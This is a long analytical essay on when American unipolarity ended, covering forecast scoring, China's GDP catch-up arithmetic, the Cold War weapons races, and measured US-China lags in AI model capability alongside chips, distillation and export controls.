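If a pole is a state with a certain share of the world's resources, it cannot stop being one just by refusing to lead. The United States tried something close to this between the world wars. In an essay published by Brookings, Kagan points out that Americans then rejected steady involvement abroad and commitments to other nations, even as their power grew. In 1939 the US Army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers. Scholars still count the United States as a pole in those years. It had a large navy and the biggest economy in the world, and within five years it had built the strongest armed forces as well.

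The answer changes if the definition includes what a state does with its resources. Mohan's definition requires a pole to provide public goods and absorb shocks, so the United States could fail to qualify if its government refused to do so. No other country meets the definition either, so the world would, oddly, have no poles even though the United States had lost none of its military strength.

Trubowitz and Harris (2019) take a middle position in *The end of the American century?*, arguing that the domestic sources of "usable power" have slowly eroded. A country can have a huge economy but lack the political support at home to use it abroad, so its influence can shrink even when its resources do not. But usable power is hard to measure, and support for using it can return quickly after an attack, as it did in 1941 and 2001.

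A government can also choose to reduce the resources themselves. On SIPRI's figures for 2025, the United States would have to cut its military budget by about 27 percent for China to reach the historical median for a great power, and by about 65 percent for the two to be equal. The first cut is not much larger than the one it made between 2010 and 2014. Rearming after such a cut would take longer than it did in the 1940s if Brooks and Wohlforth are right about modern weapons. But Congress is raising the budget, so nobody can date the end of unipolarity to such a cut.

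The Soviet Union is the clearest case of political decisions ending a state's time as a pole. In December 1991, the leaders of its republics agreed to dissolve it, which left Russia with about half of the Soviet population. The decision broke up the territory, economy and army that had made the Soviet Union a pole, and the United States has done nothing comparable since 2003.

Without such a collapse, an American choice can end unipolarity only if another state becomes a pole. American withdrawal might create one by forcing Germany or Japan to arm, as Wohlforth feared in 1999. So far it has not done so, although European governments are now spending more on defense, partly because they trust Washington less.

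The decision to trade freely with China was probably the American choice that most helped a rival. Washington supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, and Mearsheimer has since called the policy of engagement a historic blunder. Yet China's economy was already growing by 8 percent or more in most years of the 1990s, and Europe and Japan would have kept trading with it. American policy may have made China a great power some years sooner, but we still have to measure China's strength to date when it became one.

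It is also unclear how free these choices were. Engelsberg Ideas' *Unipolar America* argues that unipolar moments are short because they "invite self-defeating behaviour", and Waltz had similarly expected the strongest state to take on too many tasks. Charles Kupchan attributes Trump's foreign policy to the shift of power away from the West and to technological change that eliminated many Americans' well-paid factory jobs. If these accounts are right, the bad decisions were partly a result of unipolarity or of its decline. But the United States could have chosen not to invade Iraq, and the world would still have been just as unipolar in 2003.

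## The end dates compared and the predictions scored

The proposed end dates run from 2003 to 2025, and some scholars think unipolarity continues. The table counts each length from December 1991.

| Proposed end | Length | Power counted as | Main evidence | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, Iraq | 11 years | Influence | The war cost Washington support abroad | China's economy was a seventh the size of America's |
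| 2008, financial crisis | Almost 17 | Resources, mostly forecast | American debt and lost output, while China kept growing | The American share of world GDP recovered |
| 2008, Georgia | Almost 17 | Influence | Russia invaded an American partner unopposed | Russian troops helped break up Moldova in 1992 |
| 2013, China crosses Lind's bar | Almost 22 | Resources, low bar | Chinese military spending passed 23% of America's | The bar depends on a disputed list of great powers |
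| 2014, Crimea | 22 | Influence | Russia annexed territory and kept it | Russia's economy was an eighth the size of America's |
| 2016, Mearsheimer | 25 | Resources, low bar | China became able to put up a serious fight | In 2014 Mearsheimer already counted China as a great power |
| 2019, Yan | 27 or 28 | Resources, gap to third place | China and the US pulled away from everyone else | China had not met Yan's own conditions |
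| 2021, Afghanistan | Nearly 30 | Influence | The government Washington had built collapsed | The US also lost in Vietnam and remained a pole |
| 2022, Ukraine | 30 | Influence | Washington failed to deter the invasion | Ukraine had no American guarantee |
| 2025, Trump's return | 33 | Influence | Washington gave up much of its leading role | American resources barely changed |
| Not over | 35 at the end of 2026 | Resources, high bar | The US leads clearly in advanced weapons and technology | The same bar makes it hard to call the Cold War bipolar |

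### Where the disagreement comes from

In six of the eleven rows, power means influence. None gives the amount of influence a state needs to be the only pole, so the end date in each is that of a conspicuous American failure. But American failures are easy to find in any year. In 2006 Layne, who wanted to show that American dominance would not last, listed several: the insurgency in Iraq, the nuclear programs of North Korea and Iran, and Vietnam before them. He still called the United States a hegemon, because it "gets most of what it wants an awful lot of the time". Anyone who dates the end to Crimea or Kabul has to explain why the earlier failures did not end unipolarity.

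The end dates based on resources differ mainly because of the threshold chosen for China. China's GDP at market exchange rates passed 17 percent of America's in 2005 and half of it in 2012, and has never reached parity. Two people who accept these figures can therefore disagree by more than 20 years about when China became strong enough to end unipolarity. The choice of threshold also matters for military spending, where China passed Lind's threshold in 2013 but has never reached half of America's.

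In the abstract of their 2016 article, even Brooks and Wohlforth, the best-known defenders of continuing unipolarity, call the concept "totally inadequate" for assessing how the American position has changed since 1991. In 2023 they defended unipolarity again, this time calling it "partial", although their description of the world had hardly changed.

### The forecasts against the dates

The next table compares the forecasts of the 1990s with four of the proposed end dates and the view that unipolarity continues. "Early" means the forecaster expected the end too soon. Where a forecast gave a range, the error is measured from the end of the range closer to the proposed date.

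| Forecast | Predicted end | If 2008 | If 2013 | If 2016 | If 2022 | If not over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krauthammer, 1990 | 2020–2030 | 12 years late | 7 late | 4 late | Right | Open until 2030 |
| Layne, 1993 | 2000–2010 | Right | 3 early | 6 early | 12 early | At least 16 early |
| Waltz, 1993 | 2003–2013 | Right | Right | 3 early | 9 early | At least 13 early |
| Layne, 1997 | About 2007 | Roughly right | 6 early | 9 early | 15 early | At least 19 early |
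| Huntington, 1999 | 2009–2019 | 1 late | Right | Right | 3 early | At least 7 early |
| Wohlforth, 1999 | 2033–2036 | 25 late | 20 late | 17 late | 11 late | Open |
| Bell, late 1990s | About 2040 | 32 late | 27 late | 24 late | 18 late | Open |

Layne's 1993 forecast is right only if unipolarity ended with the financial crisis. The Iraq date also falls in his range, but he was predicting new great powers, and none appeared in 2003. Wohlforth's forecast of unipolarity lasting "as long as bipolarity" is still undecided. In 2006 Layne took this to mean until about 2030, but he also said bipolarity had lasted 45 years, and 45 years from December 1991 is December 2036. The two forecasts were therefore about 26 years apart, though Layne had put the gap at 20 years at most.

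Judging forecasters by their own definitions is fairer, and it changes some of the scores. Layne used Mearsheimer's test, under which unipolarity ends when a second state could put up a serious fight. If Mearsheimer is right that this happened around the end of 2016, the 1993 forecast was about six years early, which is respectable for a prediction made 23 years ahead. Krauthammer was waiting for powers "coequal" with the United States. His period of three or four decades has not run out, but it probably will before such a power appears, since China is very unlikely to draw level by 2030.

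In the 2006 article, listed earlier as giving no end date, Layne wrote that if current trends continued, new poles would probably emerge "in the next decade or two", meaning between 2016 and 2026. That range includes Mearsheimer's date and Yan's, which neither of Layne's earlier forecasts did. The 2006 forecast was also easier to make, because by then China had been growing quickly for another 13 years.

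Forecasts of the power gap can be scored more precisely. Layne cited a projection by the Strategic Assessment Group that by 2020 China and the European Union could each have nearly as much power as the United States. China's intelligence agency had expected China to have only a third to a half of American capabilities by then. In 2020 China had about 70 percent of American GDP at market exchange rates and about a third of American military spending. The American projection was too high on both measures, while the Chinese estimate was too low for GDP and about right for military spending.

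The table shows that Huntington got the timing right, but his forecast deserves about half marks because it got the number of poles wrong. He, Waltz and Layne all predicted a multipolar world, and the strongest case today is for a bipolar one. Of the candidate poles Waltz named in 1993, China rose, Japan stagnated and Europe never acted as a single power.

### Balancing or growth

Waltz and Layne expected American dominance to provoke the rise of rivals. If that is how the lead shrank, other states should have allied against the United States or armed against it by raising military spending faster than their economies grew. If the lead shrank only because their economies grew faster than America's, their military spending should have risen roughly in step with those economies.

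Between 1991 and 2025, China's military spending rose from about 3 to 35 percent of America's, and its GDP at market exchange rates rose from about 7 to 64 percent of America's. If both governments had kept spending the same shares of GDP on their militaries as in 1991, growth alone would still have raised the military ratio to nearly 30 percent. The rest of the increase happened because the United States cut its military spending as a share of GDP by more than China did.

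China's growth did not start as a response to unipolarity either, because it began while the world still had two poles. China began its market reforms in 1978, and its economy grew by an average of more than 9 percent a year in the 1980s.

Economic growth had also widened the American lead. In *America Unrivaled*, a collection of essays he edited, Ikenberry (2002) noted that the American economy grew by 27 percent between 1990 and 1998, against 15 percent for the European Union and 9 percent for Japan. He called the absence of balancing against the United States "the dog that has not yet barked". Germany and Japan, the obvious candidates for balancing, were renewing their alliances with Washington.

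The most promising case of European resistance came to little. In late 2000 the EU decided to create a rapid reaction force of 60,000 soldiers, which French leaders and the head of the European Commission saw as the start of an EU army. The American defense secretary, William Cohen, warned that NATO could become a "relic of the past". Layne treated the plan as evidence of leash-slipping by allies who wanted more independence. The EU has never deployed such a force, and European governments began to rearm seriously only later, because of Russia.

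Waltz was partly right about what a new great power would do with its wealth. Once China could afford a modern military, it balanced against the United States by buying missiles and submarines designed to keep American forces away from its coast. But Wohlforth was right that fear of the United States would not produce a coalition. China's neighbors also reacted to its rise, much as he had said the neighbors of a rising Asian power would. Japan decided in 2022 to raise its defense spending to 2 percent of GDP, largely because of China. Neither Waltz nor Wohlforth built his argument around the most important factor, which was that China's economy grew several times as fast as the American economy for three decades.

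Paul Kennedy came closer. According to Bunk, his 1987 book mainly argued that a great power's position depends on its relative productive capacity, and that uneven growth changes the ranking of states. This general argument has proved more accurate than the expectations his readers drew from it.

### How long catching up takes

If growth decides the matter, a simple formula gives the time a follower needs to reach the leader's level:

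years to parity = ln(leader ÷ follower) ÷ (follower's growth rate − leader's growth rate)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that both economies grow at constant, continuously compounded rates and gives the time until they are equal. A follower at 20 percent of the leader's level has to grow fivefold relative to the leader, and ln 5 is about 1.61. If it grows 6 percentage points faster, it needs 1.61 ÷ 0.06, or about 27 years, to catch up.

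The time a follower needs to catch up depends much more on the difference in growth rates than on the starting gap. A follower that starts at 10 percent of the leader's level instead of 20 needs only about 12 more years at the same pace, but halving the difference in growth rates doubles the time it needs. If the difference falls to zero, the follower never catches up.

In 1991 China's GDP at purchasing power parity was 18 percent of America's. Over the next 25 years its economy grew about 7 percentage points a year faster in real terms, and at that rate the formula puts parity around 2016. The World Economic Forum's *When will China overtake the US?* (2014) reported that the World Bank had put the crossing in 2014. Later revisions moved it by a year or two.

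At market exchange rates, China's GDP was only 6.7 percent of America's in 1991. If it had grown 7 percentage points a year faster than America's, it would have reached 17 percent after 13 years, half after 29, and parity after about 39, in 2030. It actually reached 17 percent almost exactly on schedule and half about eight years early, but then stopped gaining on America's.

### How the forecast date of parity moved

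The table applies the formula to market-rate GDP at five-year intervals, each time assuming that the pace of the previous five years would continue. That pace includes inflation and currency movements as well as real growth. The table uses today's revised figures, so forecasters at the time saw slightly different numbers.

| Year | China's GDP as % of US | China's lead in dollar growth, previous five years | Parity at that pace |
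|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10 | 7.5 points a year | 2026 |
| 2000 | 12 | 4.2 | 2050 |
| 2005 | 18 | 8.0 | 2027 |
| 2010 | 41 | 16.8 | 2015 |
| 2015 | 62 | 8.1 | 2021 |
| 2020 | 70 | 2.6 | 2034 |
| 2025 | 64 | −1.9 | Never |

Anyone who simply extrapolated the trend in 2010 would have expected China to draw level with the United States in five years. Only about 10 of the 17 points in that row came from real growth, and the American recession inflated that figure. The yuan's rise against the dollar added about 4 points a year and faster inflation in China added about 3, and neither could continue for long.

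The change after 2020 came mostly from prices. China's real growth was still about 2 percentage points a year higher than America's, but American prices rose by about 4 percent a year and Chinese prices by less than 1 percent. Normally the currency of the country with lower inflation gains value and offsets such a difference, but the yuan lost a little. Cox recalls in *Will China's economy ever overtake America's in size?* that Xi Jinping said in November 2020 it was "entirely possible" for China to double its GDP by 2035. Doubling in 15 years takes growth of about 4.7 percent a year. China has averaged 5.4 percent so far, yet its GDP in dollars has fallen relative to America's.

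Professional forecasters made more careful estimates than those in the table, but their dates moved in the same direction. At first the pandemic made them more optimistic about China, whose economy recovered sooner. Fortune (2021) reported that Oxford Economics had brought its date for China's economy overtaking America's forward from 2030 to 2029. The Centre for Economics and Business Research (CEBR), a London consultancy, forecast 2028. It assumed that China would grow 5.7 percent a year until 2025 and 4.5 percent a year after that. Its assumptions for the United States, according to the World Economic Forum (2021), were 1.9 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and 1.6 percent after that. At those rates alone, China's economy would have reached at most about 94 percent of the size of America's by 2028. The forecast therefore also depended on a stronger yuan or higher Chinese inflation, and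 neither occurred.

Forecasters then pushed back the date when they expected China's GDP to overtake America's. By January 2022 CEBR's date was 2030, according to Rapp and O'Keefe's *This chart shows how China will soar past the U.S* (2022). Goldman Sachs, which had brought its date forward to 2027 after the financial crisis, put it at about 2035 in late 2022, according to the forecasts collected in Improve the News' *Will the Chinese GDP overtake the US and if so by when*. In January 2024 a bank's economists moved theirs from 2032 to 2042. Writing on FXStreet (2024), they blamed a short-lived recovery from the pandemic and a weaker yuan, among other things. In a piece carried by Action Forex, they added that the United States had avoided the recession they expected in 2023.

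The Chinese economist Justin Yifu Lin, long an optimist, now expects China's economy to overtake America's in 2045, assuming annual growth of 4.5 percent in China and 1.6 percent in the United States (EurAsian Times (2026)). The formula gives about 2041 at those rates, so his date allows for slightly slower Chinese growth than he assumes. The article also notes that the gap in dollars may grow from $6 trillion in 2020 to more than $11 trillion in 2030. China's relative size would barely change over that decade, going from 71 to 69 percent of the US economy.

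Forecasters also used to assume that China's economy would overtake America's and keep pulling ahead. According to The Economist's *When will China’s economy overtake America’s?*, Goldman Sachs later predicted that the two would stay about the same size for decades, and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, now thinks China may get close and then fall slowly behind as its workforce shrinks. However, Cronin, in *China May Economically Surpass the United States in the Next Decade*, still considers it possible that China will overtake early.

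The IMF forecast 2026 growth of 4.5 percent in China and 2.4 percent in the United States, according to Newsquawk's *IMF World Economic Outlook*. If that difference of 2.1 points lasted and relative prices stayed the same, China's GDP would match America's around 2046. But the difference may well not last, and a demographer in Fortune (2024) expects American growth to be faster than China's by 2031. If the difference shrinks steadily to zero by 2031, China's GDP will peak at about 67 percent of America's.

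Some economists think these GDP comparisons mostly reflect currency movements. DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* (2026) objects that exchange rates can move by 10 percent in a year, which would imply absurd swings in GDP, and that China's economy is already a third larger than America's by purchasing power. This is a good argument against reading much into any one year at market rates, including 2025. The World Economic Forum article argued for using market rates because a country pays market prices for things that matter to its power, such as imported oil or advanced fighter engines. The engine example is out of date because China now builds its own, but China still imports most of its oil.

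### Why people announce the end early and recognize it late

In a chapter of Ikenberry's collection, Wohlforth tried to explain the premature announcements. He thought observers had raised the standard for unipolarity, which was also his complaint about Huntington's definition. The European powers often failed to get their way in the Balkans in the nineteenth century, but nobody stopped counting them as great powers.

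He also thought they compared the United States with the wrong things. Huntington's one example of a unipolar system was the Roman Empire, which was hardly a system of states. Others compared it with the years around 1950, when the United States and the Soviet Union together were further ahead of the other great powers than the United States alone was in 2000. Far more small states could also now defend themselves, so any great power would find it harder to impose its will. All three points still apply to most of the influence dates in the first table.

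Extrapolation is the other common cause. In 2018 Beckley published a book arguing that the United States would remain the only superpower. Layne introduced a set of reviews of it, *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, by noting that most analysts expected China's economy to pass that of the United States at market exchange rates within a few years. China's economy peaked relative to the American one in 2021, at about 77 percent of its size.

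Recognition can come late because usually no event marks a new great power's arrival. By Angus Maddison's estimates, the American economy passed Britain's in the early 1870s. Yet Layne points out that in 1896 people still generally regarded Britain as the dominant world power. Britain still had the navy and the empire, and the United States had not yet built forces to match its economy. Layne contrasts Britain's position in 1896 with its position twenty years later, when it was fighting on the Somme, to show how quickly dominance can disappear. The example also shows how long the economic change went unnoticed. China crossed Lind's threshold for military spending in 2013, eleven years before Lind published it in 2024.

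Waiting for certainty has drawbacks, but naming the year at once is also risky, because a country can cross a threshold and then fall back below it. Anyone who had set the threshold for a second pole at 70 percent of American GDP would have announced bipolarity in 2020 and had to withdraw the announcement in 2023.

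## How long the atomic monopoly and recent AI leads lasted

A lead in one technology can disappear much faster than a lead in wealth. China's GDP is still well below America's at market exchange rates after more than three decades of catching up. The Soviet Union, however, tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States did, and Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. These technology lags measure how long a follower takes to match what the leader can already do, but they don't show how much the lead is worth in the meantime.

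### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949, so the monopoly lasted a little over 49 months. American forecasts had ranged from three years to twenty. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime science, warned in September 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated about five years in the 1946 collection *One World or None*. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years because he believed it lacked good uranium ore and precision industry. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date and repeated this forecast in a memorandum of September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test.

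The scientists came closest to predicting how long the American atomic monopoly would last. They knew that other physicists could work out the principles. In August 1945 the US government also published the Smyth Report, a general account of the project that showed which methods of making bomb material had worked. The Soviet government soon printed a translation.

Spies supplied much more detail. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, described the plutonium bomb to Moscow in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without this intelligence the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, so espionage shortened the monopoly by perhaps two or three years. By 1951 Soviet scientists had also tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the copy.

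But Fuchs could not supply plutonium, and the Soviet Union needed a whole industry to make it. Groves had tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore. Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in occupied Germany. The Soviet Union then opened mines in Eastern Europe and at home, and prisoners worked many of them. Holloway cites a CIA estimate that the program employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people in 1950. Its first large reactor started up only in June 1948, and the scientists tested the bomb soon after they had enough plutonium.

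The bomb helped end the war with Japan, but it won the United States few concessions from the Soviet Union. During the monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The United States also had few bombs, about 9 in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. The monopoly may have deterred an attack on Western Europe, though nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one. It did not produce unipolarity, since a bipolar order took shape in the same years.

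### The hydrogen bomb and Bostrom's table

The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted either nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested the first one on November 1, 1952, a refrigerated device far too heavy for any bomber. The bomb the Soviet Union tested on August 12, 1953 could be carried by an aircraft, but it was about one twenty-fifth as powerful and got most of its energy from fission. The Soviet Union tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Even three years was shorter than the atomic monopoly, probably because the Soviet Union by then had reactors, laboratories and experienced weapon designers. Spies helped less this time, since the American design that Fuchs had described did not work.

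In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared races like these to see how far ahead the leader in a strategic technology usually is. He listed the year each country succeeded. The table below gives the first two countries in each race and adds months where an event has a clear date.

| Technology | First | Second | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 49 months |
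| Hydrogen bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | About 1 year |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | About 5 years |

Four of the six intervals are about a year or less, though some of the dates are debatable. For example, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the United States had a successful test, so which country came first depends on whether one counts tests or deployment.

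The list also favors short intervals because it consists of Cold War races in which both superpowers spent whatever was necessary. It omits stealth aircraft, where the American F-117 entered service in 1983 and China's J-20 in 2017. That 34-year gap fits Brooks and Wohlforth's argument that modern weapons are hard to copy. Whether AI is more like satellites or stealth aircraft depends on how much of it a follower can copy.

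### How to calculate a lag in AI

AI has no single test like the one in August 1949, so evaluators have to combine the results of many small ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. It assumes that

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and then finds the scores that best fit the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then rescales the scores so that 400 points multiply a model's odds of success by ten.

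In April 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93 percent of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an American model about as capable as DeepSeek's and found GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

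The research group Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one index. By its count, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by between 4 and 14 months. The shortest gap matches the time between two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 136.6 in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, which scored 139.3 just over four months later, in January 2025. But R1 was still weaker than OpenAI's o1, which was only five weeks older. The scores are therefore compatible with a lag of five weeks to four months, even before allowing for their margins of error.

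All of these lags measure how long ago the United States had what China has now. China may need more or less time than that to match today's best American models.

### How the lag has moved

CAISI tested another Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated how far behind open models are, which anyone can download and run. Two less formal figures come from a letter by the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) and an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which gives an upper limit.

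| Estimate | What trails the American or closed frontier | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Open models | 4 on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| The Decoder, on the British estimate, 2026 | Open models | 4 to 7 |
| Khanna, August 2026 | Chinese models | "Potentially" 3 to 6 |
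| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models | Up to 9 |

The estimates do not show a steady trend. The British institute's range was six to ten months at the start of 2025, so by its count open models have gained ground. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag of open models at three months, so by its count they have lost a little. (Open models are not all Chinese, but most of the strongest ones are.)

The lag also shrinks when a strong Chinese model appears and grows again when American companies release new ones. On Epoch AI's index, a model that Alibaba released in July 2025 was only about two points behind xAI's Grok 4, from the same month. By December, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had raised the American frontier by more than six points, and DeepSeek's new model scored slightly lower than Alibaba's, leaving a gap of almost nine points.

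If American progress speeds up, China can fall further behind in ability, measured in points, while its lag in months gets shorter. Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without the new reasoning methods. At 14 points a year, a 7-point gap equals six months. At 28 points a year, the same gap would equal three months.

### Why benchmarks, unreleased models and real use disagree

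The estimated lead depends heavily on who chooses the benchmarks. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI's estimate of eight months came from benchmarks it had fixed in advance, some of them private. Private benchmarks are a better guide because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

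Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had similarly mixed results. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But in a joint American and British test of hacking ability, it scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI warned that its estimate for K3 was unusually uncertain because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

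Some reports give the gap as a percentage of performance instead. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June 2026, down from 9 percent in May. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Such figures are a poor measure of the lead in time, because good models get similar scores on an easy test. On a high-school mathematics test in CAISI's April comparison, DeepSeek's model was only 3 points behind GPT-5.5 because both had nearly perfect scores.

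Unreleased models probably make the true lag longer than the measured one. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's models since 2023 (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The charts include three internal models from August, September and November, the latest of which is well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model (机器之心, 2026, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*). Chinese companies may have better internal models too, but they have published no comparable record. Government tests may also become less informative because, according to Khanna, CAISI had stopped publishing some of its results on Chinese models.

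In everyday use, the lag can matter less than price, since a business that only needs a model to sort invoices loses little by using one that is eight months behind. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. In November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives reported that American companies already used Chinese open models widely. They attributed this to cost, ease of customization and near-frontier performance, and said that no American open model could compete at the same price (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compared the trend with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. The chairmen were arguing for new restrictions, so they had reason to stress the danger.

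### What a follower can copy

Rivals can catch up most easily by using published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. OpenAI kept the training method for o1 secret, but the model's release showed that having a model reason at length worked. DeepSeek developed its own method within months and published it with its R1 model.

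A company can also train its model to imitate a stronger rival's answers to huge numbers of questions, a practice called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee report concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and that American firms also help supply Chinese developers with training data. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and The Decoder thought K3's poor hacking results fitted the accusation. That is plausible because American companies block many requests for help with hacking, which would leave a copied model with fewer examples to learn from. But GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier in hacking than overall, so Chinese models are not generally weak at hacking.

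A post on the forum LessWrong by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separates what China develops with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. The latter includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments and espionage. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but does little to help it overtake. If American companies stopped it, China's lag could grow well beyond what current benchmarks show, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

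Open models spread abilities further, because anyone can modify them instead of starting from nothing. In 2023 the Chinese company 01.AI based its Yi models on the design of Meta's Llama. Most of the strongest open models are now Chinese, so they help Chinese companies learn from one another and give every other country a model only several months behind the frontier.

Theft could close the gap much faster. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing hundreds of files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese companies. A thief who copied a finished model would gain even more, because a trained model is a file that can be used immediately, given enough chips to run it. By contrast, after Fuchs passed on the design of a bomb, the Soviet Union still needed four years to make the plutonium.

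### Chips, export controls and better methods

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to uranium. Since October 2022, the United States has barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, along with much of the machinery for making them. Nvidia responded by designing weaker versions for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these. The US government banned those versions too in October 2023, but it has also loosened the rules at times. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

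DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models may fall further behind. But the lag has not clearly grown in the four years since the controls began. This doesn't show that the controls failed, because the lag might have been shorter without them, and Chinese companies had stockpiled or smuggled chips. The controls also gave those companies a reason to find efficient methods and to buy from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

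Better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier, yet R1 scored 139 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Kaplan argues that such algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than five times the estimate for GPT-4 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

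Some of this progress comes after a model's initial training on text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback, can explain these gains. A follower can therefore improve considerably without a much larger initial training run.

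A simple formula shows how methods and chips combine. If both countries have the same methods, and those methods need g times less computation each year for the same result, then

lag in years = ln(leader's computation ÷ follower's computation) ÷ ln(g)

If g is 5, a follower with a fifth of the leader's computation is a year behind, and one with a tenth is about 17 months behind. If g rises to 10, the second follower's lag falls to a year. Faster algorithmic progress therefore shortens the lag if the new methods reach the follower, but would lengthen it if American companies kept them secret.

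That makes secrecy more valuable than it would be if the result depended only on computation. American companies have already become less open about their methods, and a rival cannot distill a model that it cannot query. But the companies earn money by letting people use their models, so they cannot hide the models for long without losing revenue.

Chips also affect how quickly a country finds better methods, because researchers test their ideas by running many experiments. Kaplan thinks computation may still be the most important resource for AI research. Export controls may therefore hold China back more by limiting these experiments than by limiting the size of its final training runs.

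## How long an advantage built on AI could last

American AI models have been ahead of Chinese models since 2023, with Chinese models reaching each new level of capability about seven months later on average. If that pattern continued, the United States would stay about seven months ahead indefinitely. How much such a lead matters depends on whether the leader can do something in those seven months that its rival cannot undo later.

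### What carries over from 1991

Unipolarity lasted almost 17 years even if it ended with the financial crisis of 2008, the earliest end date based on resources. A rival had to catch up in wealth, weapons, technology and military experience, all of which Americans had built up over decades. An AI lead starts in a single technology, so the four-year atomic monopoly is a closer precedent. Unlike American atomic bombs, which the government owned, the best AI models belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which sell access to them around the world.

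Some of the post-1991 record should still apply. No coalition formed against the United States, so an AI lead alone would probably not provoke one. The United States also did little to stop China from becoming a rival while its own lead was widest, and even supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which shows that a leading state doesn't automatically use its position to stay ahead.

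The most serious problem with the comparison is growth. After 1991, being ahead did not help the United States grow faster than China. If anything it was a handicap, because a poor country can copy what a rich one had to invent. AI could reverse this if the best models do most of the work of developing the next ones, since the country with the best models might then improve fastest.

### Decisive strategic advantage

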